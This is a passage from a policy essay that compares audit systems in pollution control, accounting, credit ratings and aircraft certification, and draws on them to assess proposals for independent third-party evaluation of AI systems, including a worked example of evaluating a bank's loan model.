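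India's national government included random assignment of auditors in its environmental audit rules in August 2025. The rules don't require anyone to publish the audits, and an official's findings override an auditor's if the two conflict, according to Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*. The Corporate Affairs Bulletin's *Environment Audit Rules, 2025* reports that the government left fees and the method of random assignment to later guidelines. So the national scheme began without settling several details that Gujarat's experiment had tested together.

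### What pollution readings cannot show about AI

The experiment depended on a second team being able to measure the same thing as the first. A second laboratory could do this for the nurse-ranking tool by submitting the same paired applications to the same version of the tool. A large difference between the two laboratories' results would mean that one of them had made a mistake or lied.

Tests for dangerous capabilities are harder to re-check. If one team fails to get a model to break into a computer and a second team succeeds, the first may have been lenient, but it may also have had less time or skill. Paying evaluators to agree with each other could make matters worse, because the easiest way for two teams to agree is to run the same simple, well-known test that misses the danger.

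Gujarat also had a legal limit for each pollutant, so its auditors did not have to decide how much pollution was acceptable. Nobody has set comparable limits for most AI risks. Random assignment can make auditors more willing to report bad results, but they would still lack a standard for judging which results are bad.

Random re-checks would also have less effect on an auditor that does few audits. A Gujarat audit team may take on up to 15 factories and visits each three times a year. With a 20% chance of a re-check each time, a team with a full load could expect about nine re-checks of its 45 visits. An AI evaluator that audited two developers once a year at the same rate would have a 64% chance of getting through the year without one. An authority would have to re-check nearly all of the evaluator's audits to have the same effect. Frequent random reassignment would also waste effort, since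 an evaluator may need months to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases.

Finally, the Board could punish factories. In the year before the study, it had cut off electricity or water to about 10% of them. Honest reports might have changed nothing if they had gone to an authority that couldn't impose such penalties.

### Company accounts: inspecting the auditors

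The United States continued to let companies pay their own auditors but created a body to inspect those auditors. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after false accounts at Enron and WorldCom cost investors billions of dollars. The Act required a committee of independent directors, rather than a company's managers, to choose the auditor. It also stopped audit firms from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the markets regulator, wanted to make companies change audit firms periodically, but Congress didn't require it.

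The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation that the SEC supervises. The PCAOB decides which firms may audit public companies, and it can fine those firms. It inspects the largest firms every year and the others at least once every three years. Inspectors review a selection of finished audits and look for serious deficiencies, cases in which the auditor signed an opinion without enough evidence. For example, an auditor might accept a manager's spreadsheet as proof of the company's reported $50 million in sales to a new customer, without checking that the customer had paid.

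The sales in that example could still be real. The Center for Audit Quality, an industry body, stresses that a deficiency doesn't necessarily mean the accounts were wrong and that the inspected audits may not be typical of a firm's work. A deficiency rate therefore measures how carefully auditors worked on the selected audits, not how many companies published false figures.

By that measure, auditors paid by the companies they audit often do careless work even when they know that inspectors may check it. The PCAOB found problems in 39% of all the audits it inspected in 2024 and nearly half in 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams* (2025). Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage firm audits they examined in 2025.

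The combined rate of serious deficiencies at the four largest firms, Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, fell from 26% in 2022 and 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. Flook, a journalist at Thomson Reuters, reports that the next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had rates of 34% and 33% in 2025.

An article on a Columbia Law School blog, *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), doubts that better auditing explains all of the latest fall. The earlier trend would have put the rate between 14% and 17%. The SEC had also replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and forced the board to cut its budget and staff. Audit firms can privately challenge draft findings before the PCAOB publishes them, so outsiders can't tell whether the board removed any. The article admits this is speculation. The auditors may really have improved, since the rate was already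 falling before the board changed.

Inspection gives an auditor a reason to work carefully even when the client might not care. It is also easier to introduce than random assignment, because companies still choose their own auditors. But the public has to trust the inspector, because a fall in the PCAOB's deficiency rate could mean either that auditors are working harder or that inspectors have become more lenient. The Gujarat researchers avoided this ambiguity by measuring the pollution itself.

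Illinois could have an official review a sample of AI audits each year and publish what the auditors failed to check, as the PCAOB does for company audits. The official would need the unredacted records.

### Credit ratings: choosing the most favourable opinion

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. Until the 1970s, investors paid for ratings, mainly by subscribing to the agencies' publications. The agencies then began charging the borrowers, known as issuers, partly because investors could easily copy a rating that somebody else had bought. A similar problem would arise if hospitals had to pay for audits of hiring software, since each would prefer to wait for another hospital to buy the report.

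Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled thousands of home loans into securities and wanted the highest rating for as much of each bundle as possible, because many investors could buy only highly rated debt. In a practice called rating shopping, a bank could show a planned bundle to several rating agencies, hear their preliminary views and hire the most favourable agency. The others earned little or nothing, and investors usually never learned their views.

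Shopping for ratings can mislead investors even if every agency is honest. Suppose a bundle will lose 4% of its value, and three agencies make honest estimates of 2%, 4% and 6%. If the bank hires the first agency, investors see only the 2% estimate, which is half the true loss. Once the other two agencies realise why they are losing business, they have a reason to loosen their methods.

Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that link inaccurate ratings to commercial pressure. Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two teams that judged complex bundles of debt at the same agency. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team that dealt with business, and the gap between their judgments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. Issuers paid one agency and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more where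 the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Neither study was an experiment, and differences between the companies could explain part of the second result. But both results are what we would expect if the agencies were trying to keep their clients.

In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, persuaded the credit rating agencies to charge banks upfront for reviews, so that an agency could earn something even if the bank then chose another. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 restricted the other services that agencies could sell to the issuers they rated, but issuers still choose who rates them.

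An AI developer could shop in the same way, by describing its safety tests to four audit firms and hiring the one that raised the fewest objections. The Illinois rule that an auditor's fee can't depend on its findings wouldn't prevent this, because the developer would choose the firm before the audit began. Requiring the developer to disclose every firm it had approached would at least make the shopping visible.

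### The 737 MAX: reviewers on the manufacturer's payroll

A credit rating agency has many clients, but the people who approved much of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner worked only for Boeing. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered software that repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the pilots could not recover.

The FAA, the US aviation regulator, must approve every new aircraft design, but the law lets it delegate much of the work. At Boeing, employees known as authorised representatives check parts of a design on the FAA's behalf. The FAA has delegated work in some form for more than fifty years, and regulators in other countries do the same, because a manufacturer's engineers know the product best. The FAA is supposed to delegate routine, low-risk matters and keep anything new or critical to safety for itself.

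For the 737 MAX, the FAA delegated 28 of 87 tasks (about a third) to Boeing in 2013. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91 (87%). These figures come from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation.

The committee's staff concluded that Boeing's representatives could not act independently of the company. In an internal Boeing survey from November 2016, 39% of them said they had experienced "undue pressure". Some noticed important safety problems and raised them inside Boeing but did not tell the FAA, and no rule required them to. The FAA had delegated the work to them because they knew the aircraft, but what they knew didn't always reach the FAA, which could have acted on it.

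Pressure also affected public officials. The investigation found cases in which FAA managers overruled their own experts in ways that suited Boeing, including one about the 737 MAX's rudder cables. In a draft survey from 2020, 56% of the FAA's certification staff thought that outside influence on the agency was affecting safety. The committee's report is partisan, but these two surveys came from Boeing and the FAA, which had no reason to exaggerate the problem.

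The investigation did not establish that independent reviewers would have prevented the crashes. Boeing's engineers had also made faulty assumptions about how quickly pilots would respond, and an independent reviewer might have accepted those assumptions. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had followed the rules. The committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, replied that the aircraft "was compliant and not safe", according to Good Morning America.

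In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but changed its terms. The FAA must now approve each manufacturer's employee who acts on its behalf, and manufacturers face penalties for interfering with these employees' work. Manufacturers must also tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including those that can move the aircraft's controls without a command from the pilot. Manufacturers still pay the employees who act for the FAA and decide their promotions.

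The duty to disclose is the change most worth copying for AI. A developer's own testers are usually the first to notice dangerous behaviours, and they will still do much of the testing under any system of outside audits. A law could require them to report any they find directly to an official, and protect them if they do. Embedded evaluators, who work for a different employer, would need the same channel.

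### Whether reputation and liability are enough

Defenders of the issuer-pays model argue that clients have no reason to buy an auditor's reports if nobody believes them, so an auditor with many clients should refuse to risk its reputation for one of them. The first round of EU audits of large online platforms offers some support, since the platforms' own auditors criticised 18 of the 19 platforms.

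Gujarat's old system also rewarded honesty a little. In *What Does Reputation Buy?* (2013), Duflo and colleagues measured the accuracy of 17 audit firms that factories had hired themselves. Fifteen reported less pollution on average than the re-checks found, although for eight of these the difference could have been chance. A few firms were accurate and still found clients. A firm at the 75th percentile of accuracy charged about 12% more per audit than one at the 25th, though with so few firms this difference could also be chance. Clients of the more accurate firms received about 22% fewer costly penalties, such as closure orders.

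The researchers' best explanation is that relatively clean factories paid for trustworthy auditors to show the Board that they had little to hide, while dirtier factories bought cheap, inaccurate reports. Reputation thus kept some honest auditors in business but did not make auditors honest in general.

Well-known auditors can fail too. Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, was one of the world's largest accounting firms, and the scandal destroyed it, though too late to help Enron's investors. The firm had far more to lose than Enron's fees, but the partners who handled the account depended heavily on that one client. An AI evaluator might have the same problem if a single developer provided most of the work for one of its teams.

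Liability can add to the pressure, but somebody must first discover the mistake and prove that the auditor was at fault, and the auditor must have enough money to pay. Standard & Poor's, one of the largest rating agencies, agreed in 2015 to pay $1.375 billion to settle government claims over its ratings of mortgage securities, at least seven years after it had issued the ratings. A small AI evaluator could not pay a tenth of that sum. Liability is better suited to the nurse-ranking tool, where a careless laboratory could compensate the applicants it had failed, provided they discovered the mistake.

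Reputation works best as a check on auditors when the client wants people to believe its audit. A cautious AI developer may hire a strict evaluator to distinguish itself from its rivals, as Gujarat's cleaner factories did. But audits are compulsory mainly because of careless developers, and a careless developer that must buy an audit will look for a cheap and undemanding one.

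## A full institutional design: assigned evaluators paid from a common fund

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) propose in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that companies under review should not choose their own auditors. Companies would instead pay into a common fund, and the fund's administrator would assign and pay an evaluator for each job. Their design combines assigned auditors, as in Gujarat, with inspections of finished audits, as in American accounting. It also covers disputes, publication and retesting, which most of the AI laws and bills leave vague.

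All four authors belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, and two run a project at Virginia State University that supplies methods for testing AI in everyday use. A law based on their paper would create demand for that kind of work. This is most relevant to their argument that evaluators should examine ordinary uses of AI as well as frontier models.

### Who would do what

| Body | Job |
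|---|---|
| Legislature | Decides which uses of AI need an outside evaluation |
| Standards-setting body | Writes the criteria and approves test methods |
| Designation and oversight body | Decides which independent verification organisations (IVOs) qualify, and for what work, then reviews the quality of their evaluations |
| Fund administrator | Collects fees, assigns an IVO to each job and pays it |
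| IVO | Plans and runs the evaluation and reports its findings |
| Arbitration authority | Makes binding decisions when a company refuses to share information |
| Expert panel | Reviews contested findings, using IVOs that had no part in the original evaluation |
| Regulators and courts | Decide what a finding means for the company |

The fund administrator would sit inside the oversight body but have its own governance, in which neither companies nor IVOs could take part. It would divide the money into five accounts:

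- Core verification pays for the assigned evaluations.
- A protected reserve pays for retesting, repeat studies, incident response and expert panels.
- Shared methods and new entrants covers grants for training, proficiency tests and reusable test methods.
- Public reporting pays for summaries of what evaluators are finding across many systems.
- Administration and oversight covers the registry, security, appeals and financial audits.

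The reserve is the most useful of these accounts because it would pay for second opinions that neither the client nor the auditor could veto. In an ordinary audit market, neither wants to pay for one that might embarrass them.

An IVO would receive its fee in stages as it completed the agreed work. It would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more faults, so, unlike a regulator paid by bounty, it would have no financial reason to invent violations. The oversight body would check high-stakes evaluations, any that drew credible complaints, and a random sample of others. An IVO that reached an unsupported conclusion would have to redo the work at its own expense, and one that failed seriously or repeatedly would get no new assignments.

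### A bank's loan system, from the plan to the next update

Suppose a bank rents a general-purpose model from a large developer to read personal loan applications and recommend which to approve. The case and its numbers are invented. Kalkar and colleagues propose that lawmakers decide whether such a use needs an IVO by considering, among other things, how severe and reversible the harm could be, how sensitive the data are and whether existing regulators can already check the system. Loan screening might well need an IVO under these criteria, but using the same model to draft the bank's emails would not.

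The bank pays its fee, and the administrator invites bids from IVOs that the oversight body has designated for consumer lending. Each bid is a plan for the evaluation. A committee rejects plans that are technically weak or insecure before it compares prices, which makes it harder to win with a cheap, superficial plan. The bank can object to the chosen IVO only by documenting a conflict of interest or a missing qualification.

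The winning plan names the version of the system to be tested. The IVO will submit 4,000 pairs of applications with identical finances and different names to check whether the system treats equally qualified applicants alike. The system fails if approval rates differ by more than two percentage points. The IVO will also inspect the developer's training records to check whether the developer trained the model on old lending decisions that may have been discriminatory. The IVO records the plan before testing starts and must justify any later change, so it cannot quietly loosen the limit after seeing the results. It may follow unexpected leads, but its report must keep them separate from the planned tests.

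The developer refuses to open its training records, which it considers a trade secret, and offers a short summary instead. The IVO thinks the summary is too vague, so the dispute goes to the arbitration authority, which orders the developer to let two evaluators search the records in a secure room, where they cannot copy anything. The EU's Digital Services Act similarly lets a platform object to a researcher's request for data and propose an alternative.

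The evaluators find that the developer kept no record of where a fifth of the training data came from, so the IVO reports "insufficient evidence" on the second question. Kalkar and colleagues want this to be a valid result so that a company cannot pass because information is missing. But a company that expects to fail would still prefer an inconclusive report to a bad one, so the banking regulator would have to attach a consequence to an inconclusive result, such as requiring a loan officer to review every rejection until other tests settle the question.

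Suppliers' control of data has obstructed audits. According to a study cited by Kalkar and colleagues, Michigan's unemployment agency relied on a contractor, FAST Enterprises, for data about its automated system and failed to give the state's auditor complete and timely information. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore require model developers to cooperate with evaluations of their customers' systems. Without that duty, the IVO would learn little about the model even if the bank cooperated fully.

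In the paired test, the system approves 62% of applications with one set of names and 57% with the other. The bank argues that the applications were unrealistic, so the administrator appoints an expert panel, which upholds the finding. If the panel had been unable to settle the dispute, the disagreement would have stayed in the record.

The bank changes the system's instructions. It has to work out this fix itself or hire another firm, because IVOs may not sell advice like this to the companies they evaluate. The IVO retests the system with 4,000 new pairs, in case the bank has only tuned it to the old ones, and finds that the gap has fallen to one point. The IVO also checks whether the fix has caused a new problem, such as making the system worse at predicting who will repay.

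How much each reader learns depends on their role. The oversight body receives the full report, and the bank receives a copy without the developer's secrets. The banking regulator also receives the full report, because the bank had to correct a fault. The developer learns how its model performed but nothing confidential about the bank, and standards committees get anonymous results pooled from many evaluations. The public gets a statement of what the IVO tested, the overall result and its limitations. Kalkar and colleagues do not require that statement to include the size of the gap, so a rejected applicant could learn less from it than from a New York City hiring audit, whose ratios are public.

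Two months later, the developer replaces the model. The finding covered only the old version, so the bank needs a reassessment before anyone can rely on the result. Kalkar and colleagues cite a count that leading developers release a new model about every two months on average. If a full evaluation took three months, the bank's evidence would be out of date when it arrived.

The paper does not specify how thorough a reassessment must be. A plan like those the FDA accepts for medical software would help. The bank could agree in advance to repeat the paired test on every new version, with the IVO returning for a full evaluation only if a version failed or the bank changed how it used the system.

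### Ordinary uses or frontier models

The Illinois audit law and the two US House texts concentrate on catastrophic risks from the most capable models. A loan system that wrongly rejected 10,000 people would fall far below their thresholds. Kalkar and colleagues argue that evaluators will develop expertise where there is funding, so if laws pay only for testing frontier models, evaluators will become good at answering developers' questions and stay bad at helping a bank or a school decide whether to use a product. Demand for that help could be large. In a survey they cite, 91% of North American respondents said that their organisations used AI in at least one business function.

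They also argue that tests of a model cannot reveal everything about how people use it. For example, testing the model would not show that the bank's loan officers approve its recommendations without reading them.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* raises some of the same concerns. It warns that a badly built assessment system could miss the most consequential sources of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites the narrow scope of New York City's audit law as one example.

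One argument for concentrating on frontier models is that evaluators are scarce. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter with more than 100 signatories, asks every frontier company to host several independent evaluation organisations, each with deep expertise in a different area of risk. That alone could occupy many of the people able to do this work. A fault in a frontier model can also spread to thousands of products, so one good evaluation may protect far more people than an evaluation of one bank's system. And frontier models could contribute to harms that can't be reversed, such as a pandemic, whereas a bank can reopen rejected applications and compensate the applicants.

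But the two kinds of work compete less than this argument implies. Somebody who can detect discrimination in lending usually cannot judge whether a model would help to make a virus, and a statistician at a bank regulator could learn the first job much sooner than the second. The two compete mainly for money and for people who understand the inner workings of models. It would make sense to send those specialists to frontier models first, and to begin ordinary evaluations in fields such as lending and hiring, which already have trained people and anti-discrimination laws.

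A survey from Virginia offers some support for being selective. Alaina Smith, Jasmine McKenzie and Maurice Jones reported it to the state's technology commission, which the General Assembly had told to study IVOs. Respondents considered IVOs useful mainly where harm would be "severe or hard to reverse" or where existing oversight was too weak. They rated a combination of IVOs and other mechanisms at least as favourably as IVOs alone for catching real harms, and considered technical expertise the most important condition for credible verification.

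Kalkar and colleagues, who report these results, do not say how many people responded or how the researchers chose them, so the survey is weak evidence of how widely people hold these views. It also comes from the university centre where two of the paper's authors run their project.

### When the state should do the testing

Kalkar and colleagues would bar the oversight body from evaluating AI systems itself, since it would then have to judge its own work. In *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), Stein, Gandhi and colleagues reached a different conclusion about the most dangerous risks. They compared nine audit systems, mostly American, and found that public bodies did more of the auditing where risks were severe or poorly understood, claims were expensive to verify and the information was sensitive, as with cybersecurity at nuclear power plants. Private parties do most of the checking of radio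 devices, which are less dangerous and too numerous for an agency to test individually.

The study uses this to derive three steps for assigning an audit. A government should first judge how critical the audit is, then work out who has the necessary skills, staff and access or could build them efficiently, and finally choose the type of auditor that fits. A test of whether a model could help somebody build a biological weapon is critical. It may require access to the model's inner workings, and its results could be dangerous. A public body, or experts it appoints, should therefore be directly involved. The government could leave checks of the developer's management procedures to a supervised private market, because auditors already do similar work elsewhere. The study excludes audits of finished products, but by the same reasoning, private evaluators would assess the bank's loan system.

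Stein and colleagues describe how governments have divided the work but do not measure which division works best. Some of their measures are crude. They gauge uncertainty about an industry's risks partly by the length of its technical standards, and public concern by the number of results in a news search. A government can also be formally responsible for an audit and do little of it. They class aviation as having heavy public involvement, yet the FAA delegated most of the 737 MAX's certification tasks to Boeing.

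Public testing would also need far more staff than most governments have. Stein and colleagues roughly estimate that the United States or the EU might need hundreds of people to audit AI, with up to a dozen collecting evidence on a single threat. The European AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began.

Official testers can also miss serious problems. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) describe how the US standards agency NIST regularly tested facial recognition software for years without measuring whether it worked equally well for different demographic groups. The extent of what NIST had missed became clear only after an outside project called Gender Shades examined the question. Some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. Raji and colleagues credit academics, journalists and other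 outsiders with many of the most striking discoveries of algorithmic harm.

They compare audit systems on five features: how a system chooses what to audit, how independent its auditors are, what access and legal protection they get, what professional standards they follow, and what must happen after the report. Kalkar and colleagues address all five but say little about protecting evaluators from lawsuits. Their design also gives no testing rights to unassigned outsiders. A university researcher who suspected the bank of discrimination could complain about the IVO's work but could not demand access to the system. Giving qualified outsiders a limited right to run their own tests would be a cheap way to catch what the official evaluators miss.

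### Paying for the system and keeping it independent

Kalkar and colleagues do not estimate what their system would cost. One of their precedents gives only a faint idea of the scale. Meta put $130 million into a trust to fund six years of its Oversight Board, which hears appeals over posts on its platforms, or about $22 million a year. If a country evaluated 2,000 AI systems a year at $150,000 each, the evaluations would cost $300 million a year. If the other four accounts added a third to that, the total would be $400 million.

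Large developers could easily afford their share, but $150,000 might be more than a small lender saves by using AI. Under the proposed sliding scale, bigger companies would subsidise smaller ones. The fee would also depend on how much a company changes its system, which is fair because changes create work for evaluators, but it would penalise a bank that voluntarily kept improving its system. The reserve would cover retesting, so the administrator could also use it to pay for evaluating voluntary safety improvements.

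Compulsory fees can work in principle. American drug companies have paid fees since 1992 to fund the FDA's reviews of their products. Voluntary funding is less secure. Meta's Oversight Board, for example, depends on the company to keep adding money to its trust.

A company that cannot choose its evaluator has a strong incentive to influence the body that does. Kalkar and colleagues separate many jobs, but the oversight body would still designate IVOs, judge whether their requests for information were reasonable, review their work, receive every full report and house the fund. Appointing leaders sympathetic to the companies could weaken all of these functions at once. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* likewise proposes combining accreditation and funding in one institution.

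The paper proposes safeguards for the fund, including fixed terms for the committee that assigns evaluators, published rules and a yearly independent audit. Kalkar and colleagues also suggest that the oversight body could sit outside government, like ABET, the non-profit that accredits American engineering degrees. This would free it from government salary caps and some political pressure. But a private body would still need a law allowing it to collect compulsory fees, and whoever approved its budget could underfund it even if it were a non-profit, a status that did not protect the US accounting oversight board from the SEC.

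Writing the fee formula into law would make the budget harder to cut quietly. If the fund were separate from the oversight body, a company or politician would have to capture two institutions to control both who qualifies as an evaluator and who gets the work.

### Too few evaluators and unproven tests

The pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the frontier companies' staff and contractors, a point Kalkar and colleagues take from Groves, Winecoff and Bogen's *Going pro?* (2025). The Center for Democracy and Technology describes "much cultural or social entanglement" between the two groups. Assigning evaluators would not solve this if every candidate came from the same circle. If only two IVOs were qualified for a job and one had a conflict of interest, the developer would also know in advance which one would be assigned.

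METR's eleven-week study at Anthropic, which took about half a person-year, gives a rough idea of how many people the design might need. If 3,000 high-risk systems each needed that much work, the first round would take 1,500 person-years. If each system then needed six reassessments a year, each taking a tenth as much work, those would occupy 900 full-time evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues hold that a finding about one bank should not transfer automatically to another with different customers, which would add more work. IVOs could reduce the work by examining a widely used product once and repeating only the tests that depend on local conditions.

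To enlarge the pool of evaluators, the design includes training grants and would let small IVOs specialise or bid together. Evaluators would need a professional certificate, but neither the certificate nor an institution to award it exists yet. Another idea comes from forensic laboratories, where examiners can receive simulated cases mixed in with their ordinary work. The administrator could assign an IVO a loan system with a planted bias and see whether the IVO finds it. This would measure skill more directly than an exam, and evaluators would have to treat every job as a possible test.

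Even a skilled evaluator can apply a bad test. Kalkar and colleagues want research institutions to establish what each method can reliably show, as the US nuclear regulator does when it asks for computer predictions of reactor accidents to be compared with experimental data. Researchers could check the paired loan test's results against the bank's real decisions over the following year. If the test found no gap but similar applicants were getting different answers, the test would be missing something. Being able to make this check is an advantage of starting with ordinary uses, because nobody can check a test for biological weapons against a record of real attacks.

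Until better methods exist, an IVO would have to disclose when it had no reliable way to answer a question. For frontier models, this could lead to many reports that reach no conclusion on the most dangerous risks. Kalkar and colleagues treat findings as "evidence, not verdicts" and leave the decision to regulators and courts. The bank already has a regulator that can act on a bad or inconclusive report. A similar report on a frontier model might change nothing, because none of the American bills that would let an official halt such a model has become law.
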